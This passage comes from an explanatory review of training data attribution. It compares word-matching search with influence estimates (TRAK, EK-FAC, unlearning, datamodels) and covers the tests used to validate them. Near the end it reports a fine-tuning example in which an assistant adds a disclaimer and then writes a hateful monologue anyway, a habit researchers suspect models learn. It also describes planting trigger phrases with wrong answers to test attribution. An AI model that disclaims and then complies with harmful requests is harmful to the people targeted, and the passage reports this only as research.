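Removing images at random raised the loss by 3.5 however many were removed. This is presumably the effect of retraining itself, since the original model generated the picture and so fits it better than another model would. Removing the 500 images chosen by unlearning raised the loss by a further 2.1, compared with 1.3 for the 500 chosen by DINO, a general-purpose image network. The researchers would have had to remove about 57,500 images at random, almost half the data, to get the same effect.

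Unlearning's lead over D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK that uses a different loss, is within the margin of error. D-TRAK did better on another measure, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the old and new models' pictures, which was larger after removing the images D-TRAK chose. The researchers could compare pictures this way because diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures. Without the term that protects the other training images, unlearning did no better than chance on either measure.

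Wang and colleagues also tested unlearning on a benchmark that four of them had published earlier. It consists of versions of Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, further trained on one or a few known images. The task was to find those images among 100,000 others. Unlearning did about as well as similarity scores tuned for this task when the images showed an object. It did clearly better when they showed an artist's style, because the similarity scores sometimes matched the object in the picture instead of the style.

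The method can also estimate which training images influenced one part of a picture. For a generated picture of a motorcycle next to a stop sign, unlearning only the pixels around one object at a time identified different training images for each object.

### Whether influence is symmetric

Estimating influence by unlearning the output assumes that if removing a training example would harm the model's performance on the output, then unlearning the output will harm its performance on that example. When the behaviour being measured is the loss, this is exactly true for very small changes, because swapping the two gradients in an influence function doesn't change the result, but removing an example is not always a small change.

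The three-point line shows the difference. Suppose the query is x = 2 and the right answer is 4. To unlearn the query, we subtract its terms from the sums as though it had been a training point, which gives w = (205 − 8) / (105 − 4), or about 1.950.

| Point | Change in the query's loss when the point is removed | Change in the point's loss when the query is unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | −0.009 | −0.014 |
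| B (10, 20) | +3.991 | +0.018 |
| C (1, 1) | −0.003 | −0.004 |

The signs and the order of the points are the same in both columns. But B's effect is about 460 times the size of A's when we remove the points, and only 1.3 times when we unlearn the query. Unlearning the query barely moves the line, so we can't use it to tell what would happen if B were removed. Its results are close to those of the influence function, which would be 0.017 for B and −0.014 for A. In a larger model, such differences could also change the order of the points.

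Isonuma and Titov found signs of this in language models. They show that UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv are approximately equal when each takes a single step using all its texts at once. With more steps, UnTrac became more accurate and then stayed so, while UnTrac-Inv improved for the first few passes and then gradually got worse. When each step used only one text, UnTrac-Inv did poorly throughout.

Wang and colleagues also point out that their method scores training images individually, so it can miss interactions within a group. If two images are each enough to teach the model something, unlearning the output may raise the loss on both, but the scores won't show that removing either one alone would have no effect.

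### What the methods cost

Each CIFAR-10 classifier trained on half the data took 17 seconds to train on one Nvidia A100 processor, so training 300,000 would take about 1,400 processor-hours. The image generator that Wang and colleagues studied took 16 hours to train on the same type of processor, so training it 300,000 times would take 4.8 million hours. Large language models take far more computation to train than either.

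Datamodels are most efficient when researchers know all the queries in advance. Ilyas and colleagues recorded each classifier's outputs on their chosen images, so they did not need to keep the classifiers. Someone who later wanted to trace a new output would need saved copies of the models or would have to train them again. A company whose users ask new questions every day would face this problem constantly.

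Unlearning avoids retraining but still takes a lot of computation. In the 2024 experiments, unlearning a picture took 2 minutes, and calculating the loss on every training image took about 20 hours. Those 20 hours are longer than it took to train the model, but they produce a score for every training image, whereas one retraining tests the removal of only one group of images. TRAK and similar methods process each query faster because they store shortened gradients of the training images beforehand.

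Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) reduced the time per query to a few seconds in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They first made the unlearning method more accurate by using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, but a query over 100,000 images still took about 2 hours. They then used this method to score training images for 5,000 generated pictures, and trained a small network to reproduce the rankings. The network adjusts ordinary image and caption vectors so that a generated picture's vector is close to those of the images that unlearning ranked highly. After that, tracing a new picture takes only a similarity search.

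The result is a matching method trained to imitate a causal one, and it can be no more accurate than the unlearning scores it learned from. Its training also relied on resemblance, because Wang and colleagues saved time by scoring only the 10,000 training images nearest to each generated picture in DINO's feature space. When they trained the network on images outside that group, they gave those images the lowest possible rank without checking their influence. The network would therefore have been trained to rank an influential image last if it looked nothing like the picture. Retraining could reveal such mistakes, and the researchers used it to test the method on the smaller image generator. Retraining Stable Diffusion would take too much computation, so they could check only whether the network reproduced the unlearning method's rankings.

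## Tests that tell a match from a cause

Two attribution methods may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. If they estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but Li and colleagues point out that the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. A test therefore has to compare a method's scores with a measured change in a model. The measurement should involve the same behaviour, the same change to the data and the same training process as the method's prediction. Otherwise a good method may fail because it was meant to predict something else.

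### Reading the retrieved examples

People often check a method by reading its top-ranked examples and judging whether they look relevant. *TRAK* describes this as a useful sanity check, but often "subjective and unreliable". The check also favours matching, which ranks texts by the same resemblance that makes them look relevant. The reader can see the document and the output, but not what the model would have produced without the document.

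*TRAK* gives an example from CLIP, a model that learns which captions go with which images. For a picture of giraffes whose caption didn't mention giraffes, the nearest training images all showed giraffes. The images that TRAK ranked highest had captions containing "a couple of animals", and some showed no giraffe, so most people would probably call them less relevant than the giraffe images. But in retraining tests on 100 image-caption pairs, removing TRAK's choices weakened the link between image and caption about three times as much as removing the nearest images.

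Readers can also think of a reason why almost any document might have helped. *TRAK* suggests that a model could learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian". One reader might dismiss that text as irrelevant and another might accept it as a pattern for the model to copy, but neither would know whether it changed the answer. Human ratings are a good test of whether a text is on topic or gives factual support, but not of whether it influenced the model.

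### Removing examples and retraining

The remove-and-retrain test deletes the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far the output changes:

effect = average output with all the data − average output without the group

Both averages require several training runs, because the output also varies with the seed. Suppose the probability of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. With ten runs for each average, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/10), or about 0.022. A change of less than about 0.045 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers usually remove groups of examples because removing a single example tends to have a much smaller effect than that.

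If the output changes by more than chance would explain, it depended on something in the group. The test doesn't show which examples mattered, and a few may account for the whole effect. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have learned the answer from these examples, because it could also have learned it from other texts in the data.

The way researchers choose the group can make this problem worse. They usually take the examples with the highest individual scores, which Tailor and colleagues say ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times. A group might consist of 100 copies of one page, while a different page with the same fact stays in the data. The test would then find no effect, although removing the other page as well would have shown a large one.

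Deletion is only one way to change the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes examples selected by an influence method and compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting them. It cites earlier findings that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of deletion and upweighting. A method that does badly on a deletion test could still be useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

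### Removing equal numbers of matches and influential examples

The most direct way to distinguish resemblance from influence is to run the removal test on several groups of the same size:

1. Choose some queries and record the model's output on each.
2. For each query, select one group of documents by matching, one by estimated influence and one at random.
3. Select a fourth group of close matches to which the influence method gives low scores.
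4. Delete one group at a time and retrain with several seeds. Retrain on the full data with the same seeds.
5. Compare the average change in output for each group.

| Documents removed | What a large change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Closest matches | The output depended on texts that resemble it |
| Highest estimated influence | The influence method found texts that mattered |
| Random documents | The output changes when the model loses almost any data |
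| Close matches with low estimated influence | The influence method missed texts that mattered |

The random group provides a baseline, since removing any documents may change the output a little. The fourth group is useful because the first two may overlap heavily. If they share 80 of their 100 documents, removing either will have a similar effect, even if the matching method found the important documents only because they happened to resemble the query. The fourth group contains close matches on which the methods disagree. If removing it has no more effect than removing random documents, the output didn't depend on those matches. A fifth group, of documents rated influential that don't resemble the query, would test whether matching misses documents that affect the output.

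The groups should also contain similar amounts of text, because deleting 100 long documents removes more data than deleting 100 short ones. This matters particularly for gradient methods, which Chang and colleagues found often retrieved long, irrelevant passages unless every gradient was scaled to the same length. Every model should continue training for the same number of steps.

Researchers have run parts of this comparison. *TRAK* compared the effects of removing three sets of texts from the fine-tuning data of a language model with 300 million parameters: the texts that TRAK ranked highest, BM25's closest matches, and the texts that stated the facts in question. The drop in accuracy, averaged over 50 queries and eight models, was largest for TRAK's set. Wang and colleagues' experiment on generated pictures included a random group as well as groups chosen by similarity and by estimated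 influence.

Li and colleagues built something like the fourth group into their training data. They fine-tuned a model on examples that paired a trigger phrase with a wrong answer in certain contexts and the right answer in others. A method that only matched the phrase would retrieve both kinds, so they counted how many of the examples with right answers each method ranked highly. They also deleted the top-ranked tenth of the data and retrained the model to check whether those examples had caused the wrong answers.

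### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test checks only the examples at the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the scores of the whole training set at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the data, all the same size, and train one or more models on each. They predict the output for a subset S by adding up the scores of its members:

g(S) = sum of the scores of the examples in S

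They then rank the subsets by these predictions and by the actual outputs, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σ dⱼ² / (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of subsets and dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers usually report the average over many queries.

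Suppose there are six documents and five subsets of three documents each. An influence method gives documents 1 to 6 scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.10. BM25 gives them scores of 3, 9, 1, 7, 2 and 6.

| Documents in subset | Influence total | BM25 total | Average output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 (1) | 13 (3) | 0.70 (1) |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.35 (2) | 12 (4) | 0.40 (3) |
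| 2, 3, 6 | 0.20 (3) | 16 (1) | 0.45 (2) |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.15 (4) | 10 (5) | 0.30 (4) |
| 4, 5, 6 | −0.05 (5) | 15 (2) | 0.20 (5) |

The influence method puts only two subsets in the wrong order, so its squared differences add up to 2 and its LDS is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. BM25's squared differences add up to 16, which gives an LDS of 0.2. The test can compare any two methods that score every document, even ones that don't claim to measure influence.

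Five subsets are far too few in practice, because a random ordering would score 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 random halves of the data, and *TRAK* says that 100 to 500 models are enough when averaging over many queries. The same models can test every query and every method, but training them is still impractical for the largest language models.

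Random variation between training runs lowers the score even if the method is perfect. In the table, the second and third subsets have outputs of 0.40 and 0.45, so a slightly different set of seeds could reverse them. Vary and colleagues derive the size of this effect for ordinary correlation, and Spearman's correlation behaves similarly:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. With their typical λ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 classifiers, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.24 with one seed and 0.39 with five. With their λ of 0.39 for fine-tuned GPT-2, it would be measured as 0.42 with one seed. A lower LDS on one dataset than another may therefore reflect noisier training rather than worse attribution.

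Adding more subsets doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the variance between seeds, which takes only two seeds per subset, and subtract its contribution. In their tests, this could reproduce the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a smaller bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 without it.

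LDS also assumes that influences add up. Suppose a model gives an answer only if it trains on at least one of documents 1 and 2 and at least one of documents 3 and 4. All four documents matter equally, so a fair method gives them equal scores, and adding those scores predicts the same output for every pair. But only four of the six pairs produce the answer. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern of outputs, where a model of the interactions predicts every result correctly. When all the predictions are equal, the correlation is undefined, and the paper reports it as undefined instead of zero.

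Duplicates cause a related problem. *GRASP* (2026) calls additive predictions brittle for data that contains duplicates and clusters of related documents. Random subsets also rarely show what happens when a widely repeated fact is missing. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of a large dataset will leave out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws. A method could therefore get a high LDS without being tested on that case. It could also score well by predicting the combined effect of thousands of documents while being wrong about the ten documents a user would see first. Both possibilities follow from how the test works, but this doesn't show how often such errors occur.

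### Taking one more training step

Chang and colleagues couldn't retrain their 8-billion-parameter model, so they measured what a retrieved text would teach it if training continued. Their test starts from the final model, keeps the training settings the same, and takes one step on one retrieved text. The tail-patch score is the resulting change in the probability of the answer, averaged over the ten highest-ranked texts:

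tail-patch score = average of [P(answer after the step) − P(answer before the step)]

Each text starts from a fresh copy of the model, so the ten steps don't build on each other. The researchers then average the score over all the queries.

Like any single further step, this measures what a text could still teach the model, not what the model would have lacked without it. The score can therefore be low for the texts the model learned best. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts, because the model learns them early and their gradients are small by the end of training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the most influential past examples may not be the best ones to show the model next.

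A tail-patch also seems likely to favour gradient methods. Many influence scores use the dot product of two gradients, which approximates the effect of one small training step. So these methods, unlike BM25, choose texts by estimating the quantity that the test measures.

Using gradients doesn't guarantee a good result. In Chang and colleagues' test, the texts that TRAK retrieved slightly lowered the probability of the answers, while those that BM25 retrieved raised it. The test compares methods fairly if the goal is to find texts that would change the finished model, but its bias matters when people treat the result as a measure of where the answer came from.

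The score also doesn't measure the step's other effects on the model. A text that repeats "United States" 50 times might make that answer more likely for every question about a country. Measuring the change on unrelated queries would help identify such texts. Comparison with a random group is useful here too. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) takes a step on a whole group of retrieved texts and finds that random texts score lower than texts chosen by any method it tested. It also retrains models in full and concludes that the results support using the test that needs less compute.

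### Training the finished model further

Further training, the reference standard that Wei and colleagues propose for people who have only the finished model, extends this idea to many steps. It compares the results of continuing to train with and without example k:

sensitivity = E[B(after further training without k) − B(after further training on everything)]

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of the extra training itself. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders of the data, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. They also reduced the noise by subtracting a small share of the example's loss at every step, so the result didn't depend on when the example would have appeared in training.

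The three-point line shows how much a model's sensitivity to an example can differ from the example's original contribution. The line is already the best fit, so further training on all three points doesn't change it. The table shows how the prediction at x = 2 changes when one point is missing, with a step size of 0.001.

| Missing point | Change after ten further steps | Change after a complete refit |
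|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | +0.068 | +0.075 |
| B (10, 20) | −0.182 | −1.905 |
| C (1, 1) | +0.017 | +0.018 |

Ten steps of further training show about 90% of the effect of removing A or C, but less than 10% of the effect of removing B. Without B, the remaining points pull the line only weakly towards its new position, so it moves there much more slowly. The measured effect therefore depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave the right length as an open question. A neural network might never reach the result of retraining from scratch, because it could settle near its old parameters.

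This standard also somewhat favours gradient methods, because several of them approximate a short period of further training. Wei and colleagues argue that these methods are better suited to predicting the effects of further training than the results of retraining. Close agreement with further training is good evidence that a method measures the model's sensitivity to an example, but it doesn't establish what the example contributed during the original training.

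### Planting a known source

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by controlling where the model learns a fact. They can invent a fact, put it in a few documents, train a model on them and check whether a tracing method finds those documents. Because the fact is invented, the model shouldn't be able to learn it anywhere else. Recall is the share of the planted documents that the method finds.

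Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used real facts and grammatical patterns instead, and checked the source by retraining:

1. Find the training sentences that contain a fact or pattern, and remove them.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data.
3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Test whether the attribution method ranks the removed sentences highly for those queries.

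The third step matters because a fact's presence in the data doesn't show that the model learned it there. For each fact, the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both of the things it connected, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Fewer than half of the facts the full models had learned passed the check, leaving 52 for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 261 for one trained on Wikipedia.

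The filters may have missed some ways of stating a fact, and the models could also have guessed some answers from related texts. Filtering helped with a few questions. For example, a model might correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because, with Warsaw gone from the data, Warsaw was no longer a plausible alternative. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed for each model, so some facts may also have passed or failed by chance.

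Even after this check, the score measures how well a method recovers one kind of text. The filtered model shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but other sentences may have mattered too. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, but the test would count selecting that sentence as a mistake because it doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun.

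Tests that score attribution methods on whether they recover supporting texts probably favour search. Chang and colleagues say that tracing facts is a highly lexical task that suits BM25, and *TRAK* attributes its low score to the benchmark rather than the method. Both comments are about real facts, but the bias could be even stronger with invented ones. If an invented name appears only in the planted documents, a search for that name will find them all, whatever the model learned from them. In one task in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 found every planted document.

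Rewording the fact and adding decoys that share its vocabulary would make the test harder for search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that recall depended much more on decoys and the number of documents per fact than on how many facts the researchers planted.

Tests on planted behaviours need baselines too. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies a model that trains on its own attempts and learns to use the nonsense word "QZXBT", and asks which attempts taught it to do so. If a tenth of the attempts contain the word, a random ranking will be right a tenth of the time, so a method must beat that rate. By the end of training, the model also assigns higher probability to text containing the word. The researchers therefore compare each method with a simple ranking by probability, and test it on pairs of attempts that the model rates as equally probable.

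An exact calculation of leave-one-out influence could fail a planted-source test. If ten documents state an invented fact and any five are enough to teach it, removing one changes almost nothing. The calculation would correctly score all ten near zero, but passing the test requires ranking them first.

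## How far the two rankings agree in language models

Most comparisons of matching and influence in language models use facts, because researchers can check which training texts state a fact. They can then test whether those texts are also the ones that affect the model's answer.

### Tracing facts to training texts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on more than a million fill-in-the-blank examples made from encyclopedia summaries. They selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they treated every training sentence that stated it as a correct source.

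BM25, which does not use the model, did best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6%. A score of 100% would mean that a correct source always came first. The gradient method TracIn reached 62.4% at its best, similarity between the model's internal vectors reached 64.3%, and the two combined reached 67.7%.

BM25's lead may have been larger on the full data. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues scored only a small set of candidates for each query: every correct source, BM25's top 100 results and 200 random examples, half of which had the same answer as the query. This did not change BM25's score, but it left the other methods far fewer wrong examples to rank too highly. Chang and colleagues later found that TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per fact to 0.001 when it had to choose from 19.6 million sentences.

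Gradient methods also had a disadvantage in this test. mT5 was pretrained on data that included Wikipedia, so it may have already partly learned some of the facts it appeared to learn in fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation, because a model that already predicts an example well has little gradient left for a method to detect. To avoid it, they built a second test from invented facts about numbered entities, with each entity's name written in four ways, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". TracIn now scored 100%, internal vectors 99.6% and BM25 87.7%. The new facts removed saturation, but the varied names also made word matching harder, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

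Later benchmarks have also disagreed about which kind of method is better, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out.

### Finding the fact and moving the model

Chang and colleagues measured how well different methods find passages that state a fact, and how much the passages these methods retrieve affect the model. They searched the 365 million passages in the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts. A second language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found about one in eight wrong. They measured effect with the tail-patch score, the average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

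| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar, a gradient method | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the facts, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. Each test tends to favour the method that did better on it.

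BM25's smaller effect wasn't just due to poor retrieval, since even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar chose. Chang and colleagues showed this by repeating the comparison on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia summaries, which were labeled with the facts they stated. A training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.41 points for BM25's choices and 0.90 for TrackStar's.

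The tail-patch score can be low for texts that the model has already learned well, so a low score doesn't mean that a statement of the fact mattered less in the original training. The researchers also traced the correct answer to every question, including the 1,592 of 5,415 that the model got wrong. For those, the scores measure what would push the model towards an answer it didn't give.

### What the influential texts contain

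For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% at least partly matched a name in the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages can make an answer more likely in general. For example, repeated mentions of English could make "English" a likelier answer to any question about a language. Other passages support a guess. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable answer.

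Some of TrackStar's results looked like plain errors. For the question of where Cadillac was formed, its top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games. A disagreement with BM25 can therefore mean either that TrackStar found an influence that word matching misses or that its estimate was wrong.

Sindlinger and colleagues had better evidence about where their models learned facts, because they checked the source by retraining. For the Wikipedia facts that passed this check, they examined the ten most influential sentences according to K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. Only 19% mentioned both things the fact connected, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that mentioned one may have mattered, since the researchers had also removed many such sentences before retraining. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos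 Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more weight when the text contains little else.

Even in tests that used retraining to check the source, neither BM25 nor the influence methods did better in every comparison. When the query depended on a reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself", all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the right pattern, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best influence method reached 86%, which was higher than BM25.

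These results depended partly on how the researchers formed the query. They ranked each sentence by its score for a correct statement minus its score for an incorrect one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels "Paris", so BM25 favors sentences that mention France. BM25 did much better on facts when the query was the correct statement alone.

The two rankings may also become more alike as models improve. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar ranked statements of the facts higher for larger models and as training went on. The researchers conclude that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact. Another possible explanation is that influence estimates are less noisy for better models. The gap was still large at 8 billion parameters, and three model sizes are too few to predict whether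 it would close in the much larger models companies now use.

### Agreement on ordinary prompts

Most outputs don't have a short list of correct sources, so Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues compared the two rankings directly in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. With the help of Google's Gemini, they wrote 100 prompts, such as "Water boils at a temperature of", and had six small language models continue them. For each prompt and response, they ranked the same 100,000 random web documents by BM25 and by EK-FAC's estimate of influence. Even with every document cut to 300 tokens, the influence estimates for OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took about an hour per prompt on 16 processors.

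For that model, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common on average. This is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, which is one shared document for every ten prompts. Still, someone who read only one list would miss an average of 89 of the 100 documents on the other.

Agreement varied widely around the average, from almost complete on some prompts to none on others. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents in the two rankings matched very closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", the researchers saw nothing in common between the two lists. Only the first prompt names a subject, but the study didn't sort prompts by type, so it can't show whether this generally affects agreement.

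Anders and colleagues also checked how far down one ranking they had to go to find the other's top 100.

| Documents taken from the second ranking | Share of BM25's top 100 found by influence | Share of influence's top 100 found by BM25 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

A document that closely resembled the output usually had a fairly high influence score. Influential documents resembled the output less reliably, and about a third of the most influential ones weren't in the top fifth by resemblance. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly because a text can affect an answer without stating it.

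Agreement also depended on the influence method. When the researchers left out curvature and used only the dot product of two gradients, the overlap fell from 11% to 1%. They conclude that better influence estimates agree more with similarity. That may be right, but part of the higher overlap with curvature could come from correcting an obvious error, in which documents with large gradients tend to rank highly for unrelated queries. Correcting this would bring the ranking closer to any list of relevant documents, so it need not mean that a perfect estimate would agree with BM25 much more than EK-FAC does.

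Two other choices affect what the overlap means. The researchers ranked documents by the size of their influence and ignored its direction, so a document that made the response less likely could still rank near the top. They also used the same documents for all six models, regardless of what each was trained on, so for some models the scores may include documents that weren't in the training data.

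### Why another study found almost no agreement

Schoenegger and Roth, in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 12 methods based on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, outside embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets for tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering. For each combination, they ranked 1,000 random training documents. The correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible, and agreement between different kinds of method was generally low. Results were similar for every model.

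The contradiction is smaller than it seems. Anders and colleagues found their 11% overlap in the top 0.1% of documents, which would be a single document in a sample of 1,000. A correlation over the whole sample mostly reflects the order of documents that have little to do with the query. Two methods could agree on the few documents that matter and order the rest differently. The fine-tuning data may also have contributed, because many examples used similar instructions, and BM25 often matched that shared wording instead of the task's content.

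Schoenegger and Roth also compared the methods on random pairs of documents instead of whole rankings, testing whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only methods of the same kind consistently exceeded 75%. Among methods of different kinds, only pairings of a shared-word method with an embedding method exceeded 65%.

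Simple gradient methods were good at predicting which of two documents an influence function would rank higher, even though the overall correlation between their rankings and the influence function's was negligible. This may be because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in exactly the reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. If the order matched for some queries and was reversed for others, the correlations could average out to nearly zero while the predictions stayed accurate. That wouldn't help someone with a new query, who wouldn't know whether the ranking was reversed.

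### Texts that look relevant and texts that have an effect

Similarity between the model's own vectors is a possible compromise between shared words and gradients, since the vectors reflect how the model processes each text. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues compared this similarity with two gradient methods on OLMo-3-7B and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. For 1,000 queries, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the relevance of each method's top example from 1 to 5. The researchers also took one training step on each method's top eight examples together and measured how much more probable the response became.

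| Method | Average relevance | Rise in the response's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| LoGRA, an earlier gradient method | 2.49 | 0.55 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99 |

Representation similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but its examples had only about a quarter of the effect on the model. Someone who judged the two methods by reading their results would therefore have chosen the one whose examples changed the model less. LoRIF did best on both measures, so a method can find texts with a larger effect without losing relevance.

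The single training step favours gradient methods, but Li and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 small, a smaller model, five times on each of 100 random halves of its training data. In this test, the linear datamodeling score was 0.01 for representation similarity, 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF and 0.39 for EK-FAC.

In this test, representation similarity was almost no help in predicting how the model's output would change with its training data. But the test adds up similarity scores, which aren't designed for that, so a method could fail it and still rank a few important examples at the top. The test also used only the last token's final-layer vector, and other vectors might work better.

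### Searching first and estimating influence second

Estimating influence across a whole training set takes a lot of storage and computation. TrackStar's index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. Anders and colleagues calculate that EK-FAC would need about 20 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 processors to trace 1,000 prompts through a billion documents. To reduce this work, researchers can use BM25 to pick a shortlist and estimate influence only for the documents on it. Akyürek and colleagues did something similar in 2022, but they added all the correct sources to the shortlist themselves, so it couldn't miss any.

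The two 2026 studies give conflicting advice on which method to use first. Anders and colleagues favour searching by similarity and then refining the results by influence. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a first method of the same kind as the second, which would rule out BM25 as a filter for a gradient method.

Anders and colleagues tested their proposal by mixing BM25's top 100 documents for each query with 100 random documents and scoring them all by influence. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a document drawn from BM25's top 100 scores higher than one drawn from the random 100. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the influence scores gave 0.83. When they instead took the 100 most influential documents and scored them with BM25, the AUC was only 0.63.

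The higher figure shows only that documents chosen by BM25 tend to have more influence than random ones. The researchers interpret it as support for searching with BM25 first, but a shortlist also has to include the documents with the most influence, and the 0.63 is the better guide to that. It means BM25 scored an influential document higher than a random one only 63% of the time. BM25 may separate the two somewhat better within a single query, because the researchers pooled all 100 queries, and BM25 scores for different queries aren't on the same scale.

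The overlap figures imply that using BM25 to narrow the 100,000 documents to 1,000 before running the influence method would reduce that method's work by 99% but discard 72 of the 100 most influential documents. Keeping 20,000 would reduce the work by only 80% and still discard about 35 of them. A real search would probably have to keep a much smaller fraction, because even 1% of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training data is 32 million, far more than the few hundred or few thousand on a practical shortlist.

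Li and colleagues describe an example in OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data that a search might well miss. A user asks for a hateful monologue set in a fictional future, and the assistant adds a disclaimer but writes it anyway. Both gradient methods ranked this example as the most influential for many queries, including one about a legal negligence case and one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Representation similarity didn't retrieve it for those queries. The researchers suggest that the model learned from it a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. But they didn't remove the example and retrain, and it could have ranked first for so many different queries just because its gradient is unusually large.

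A first stage based on gradients might keep more examples of this kind. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small network to reproduce the rankings a gradient method produces for a larger language model, so later searches only have to compare vectors. Wang and colleagues' faster method for generated pictures works in much the same way. But using gradients in both stages doesn't guarantee a good shortlist, because Schoenegger and Roth found negligible correlation even between simple gradient scores and an influence function.

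Whether a search is good enough depends on its purpose. If an engineer wants to know which of the documents about a subject affected an answer, BM25 can supply the candidates and an influence method can rank them. But an empty shortlist is very little evidence that nothing in the training data caused a strange behaviour. To check, she could estimate influence for a random sample of the rejected documents, but the sample would have to be large. In the example where BM25 kept 1,000 documents and missed 72 influential ones, a sample of 5,000 rejected documents would contain only about four of the 72.

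Neither Anders and colleagues nor Schoenegger and Roth retrained a model to check their influence scores, so they measured how far the methods agreed, not how well either method found causes. Some of the documents that BM25 missed may have had little effect, in which case it missed fewer influential documents than these figures suggest. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highly and BM25 didn't, then retraining, would show whether they mattered.

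## When a close match is not a cause

Researchers have sometimes deleted close matches, retrained the model and found that it behaved much as before. A training example may resemble the query but have a different label, or share the query's wording in a context that changes what the model learns. It may contain the right answer when the model instead learned a method for working it out. Sometimes the data that caused a behaviour has no visible connection to it, so a search for similar text would not find it.

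### The same picture with a different label

A training photograph of a dog helps a classifier recognize other dogs if it is labeled "dog", but makes the classifier worse at this if it is labeled "cat". A method that compares only the pictures gives the photograph the same score in both cases.

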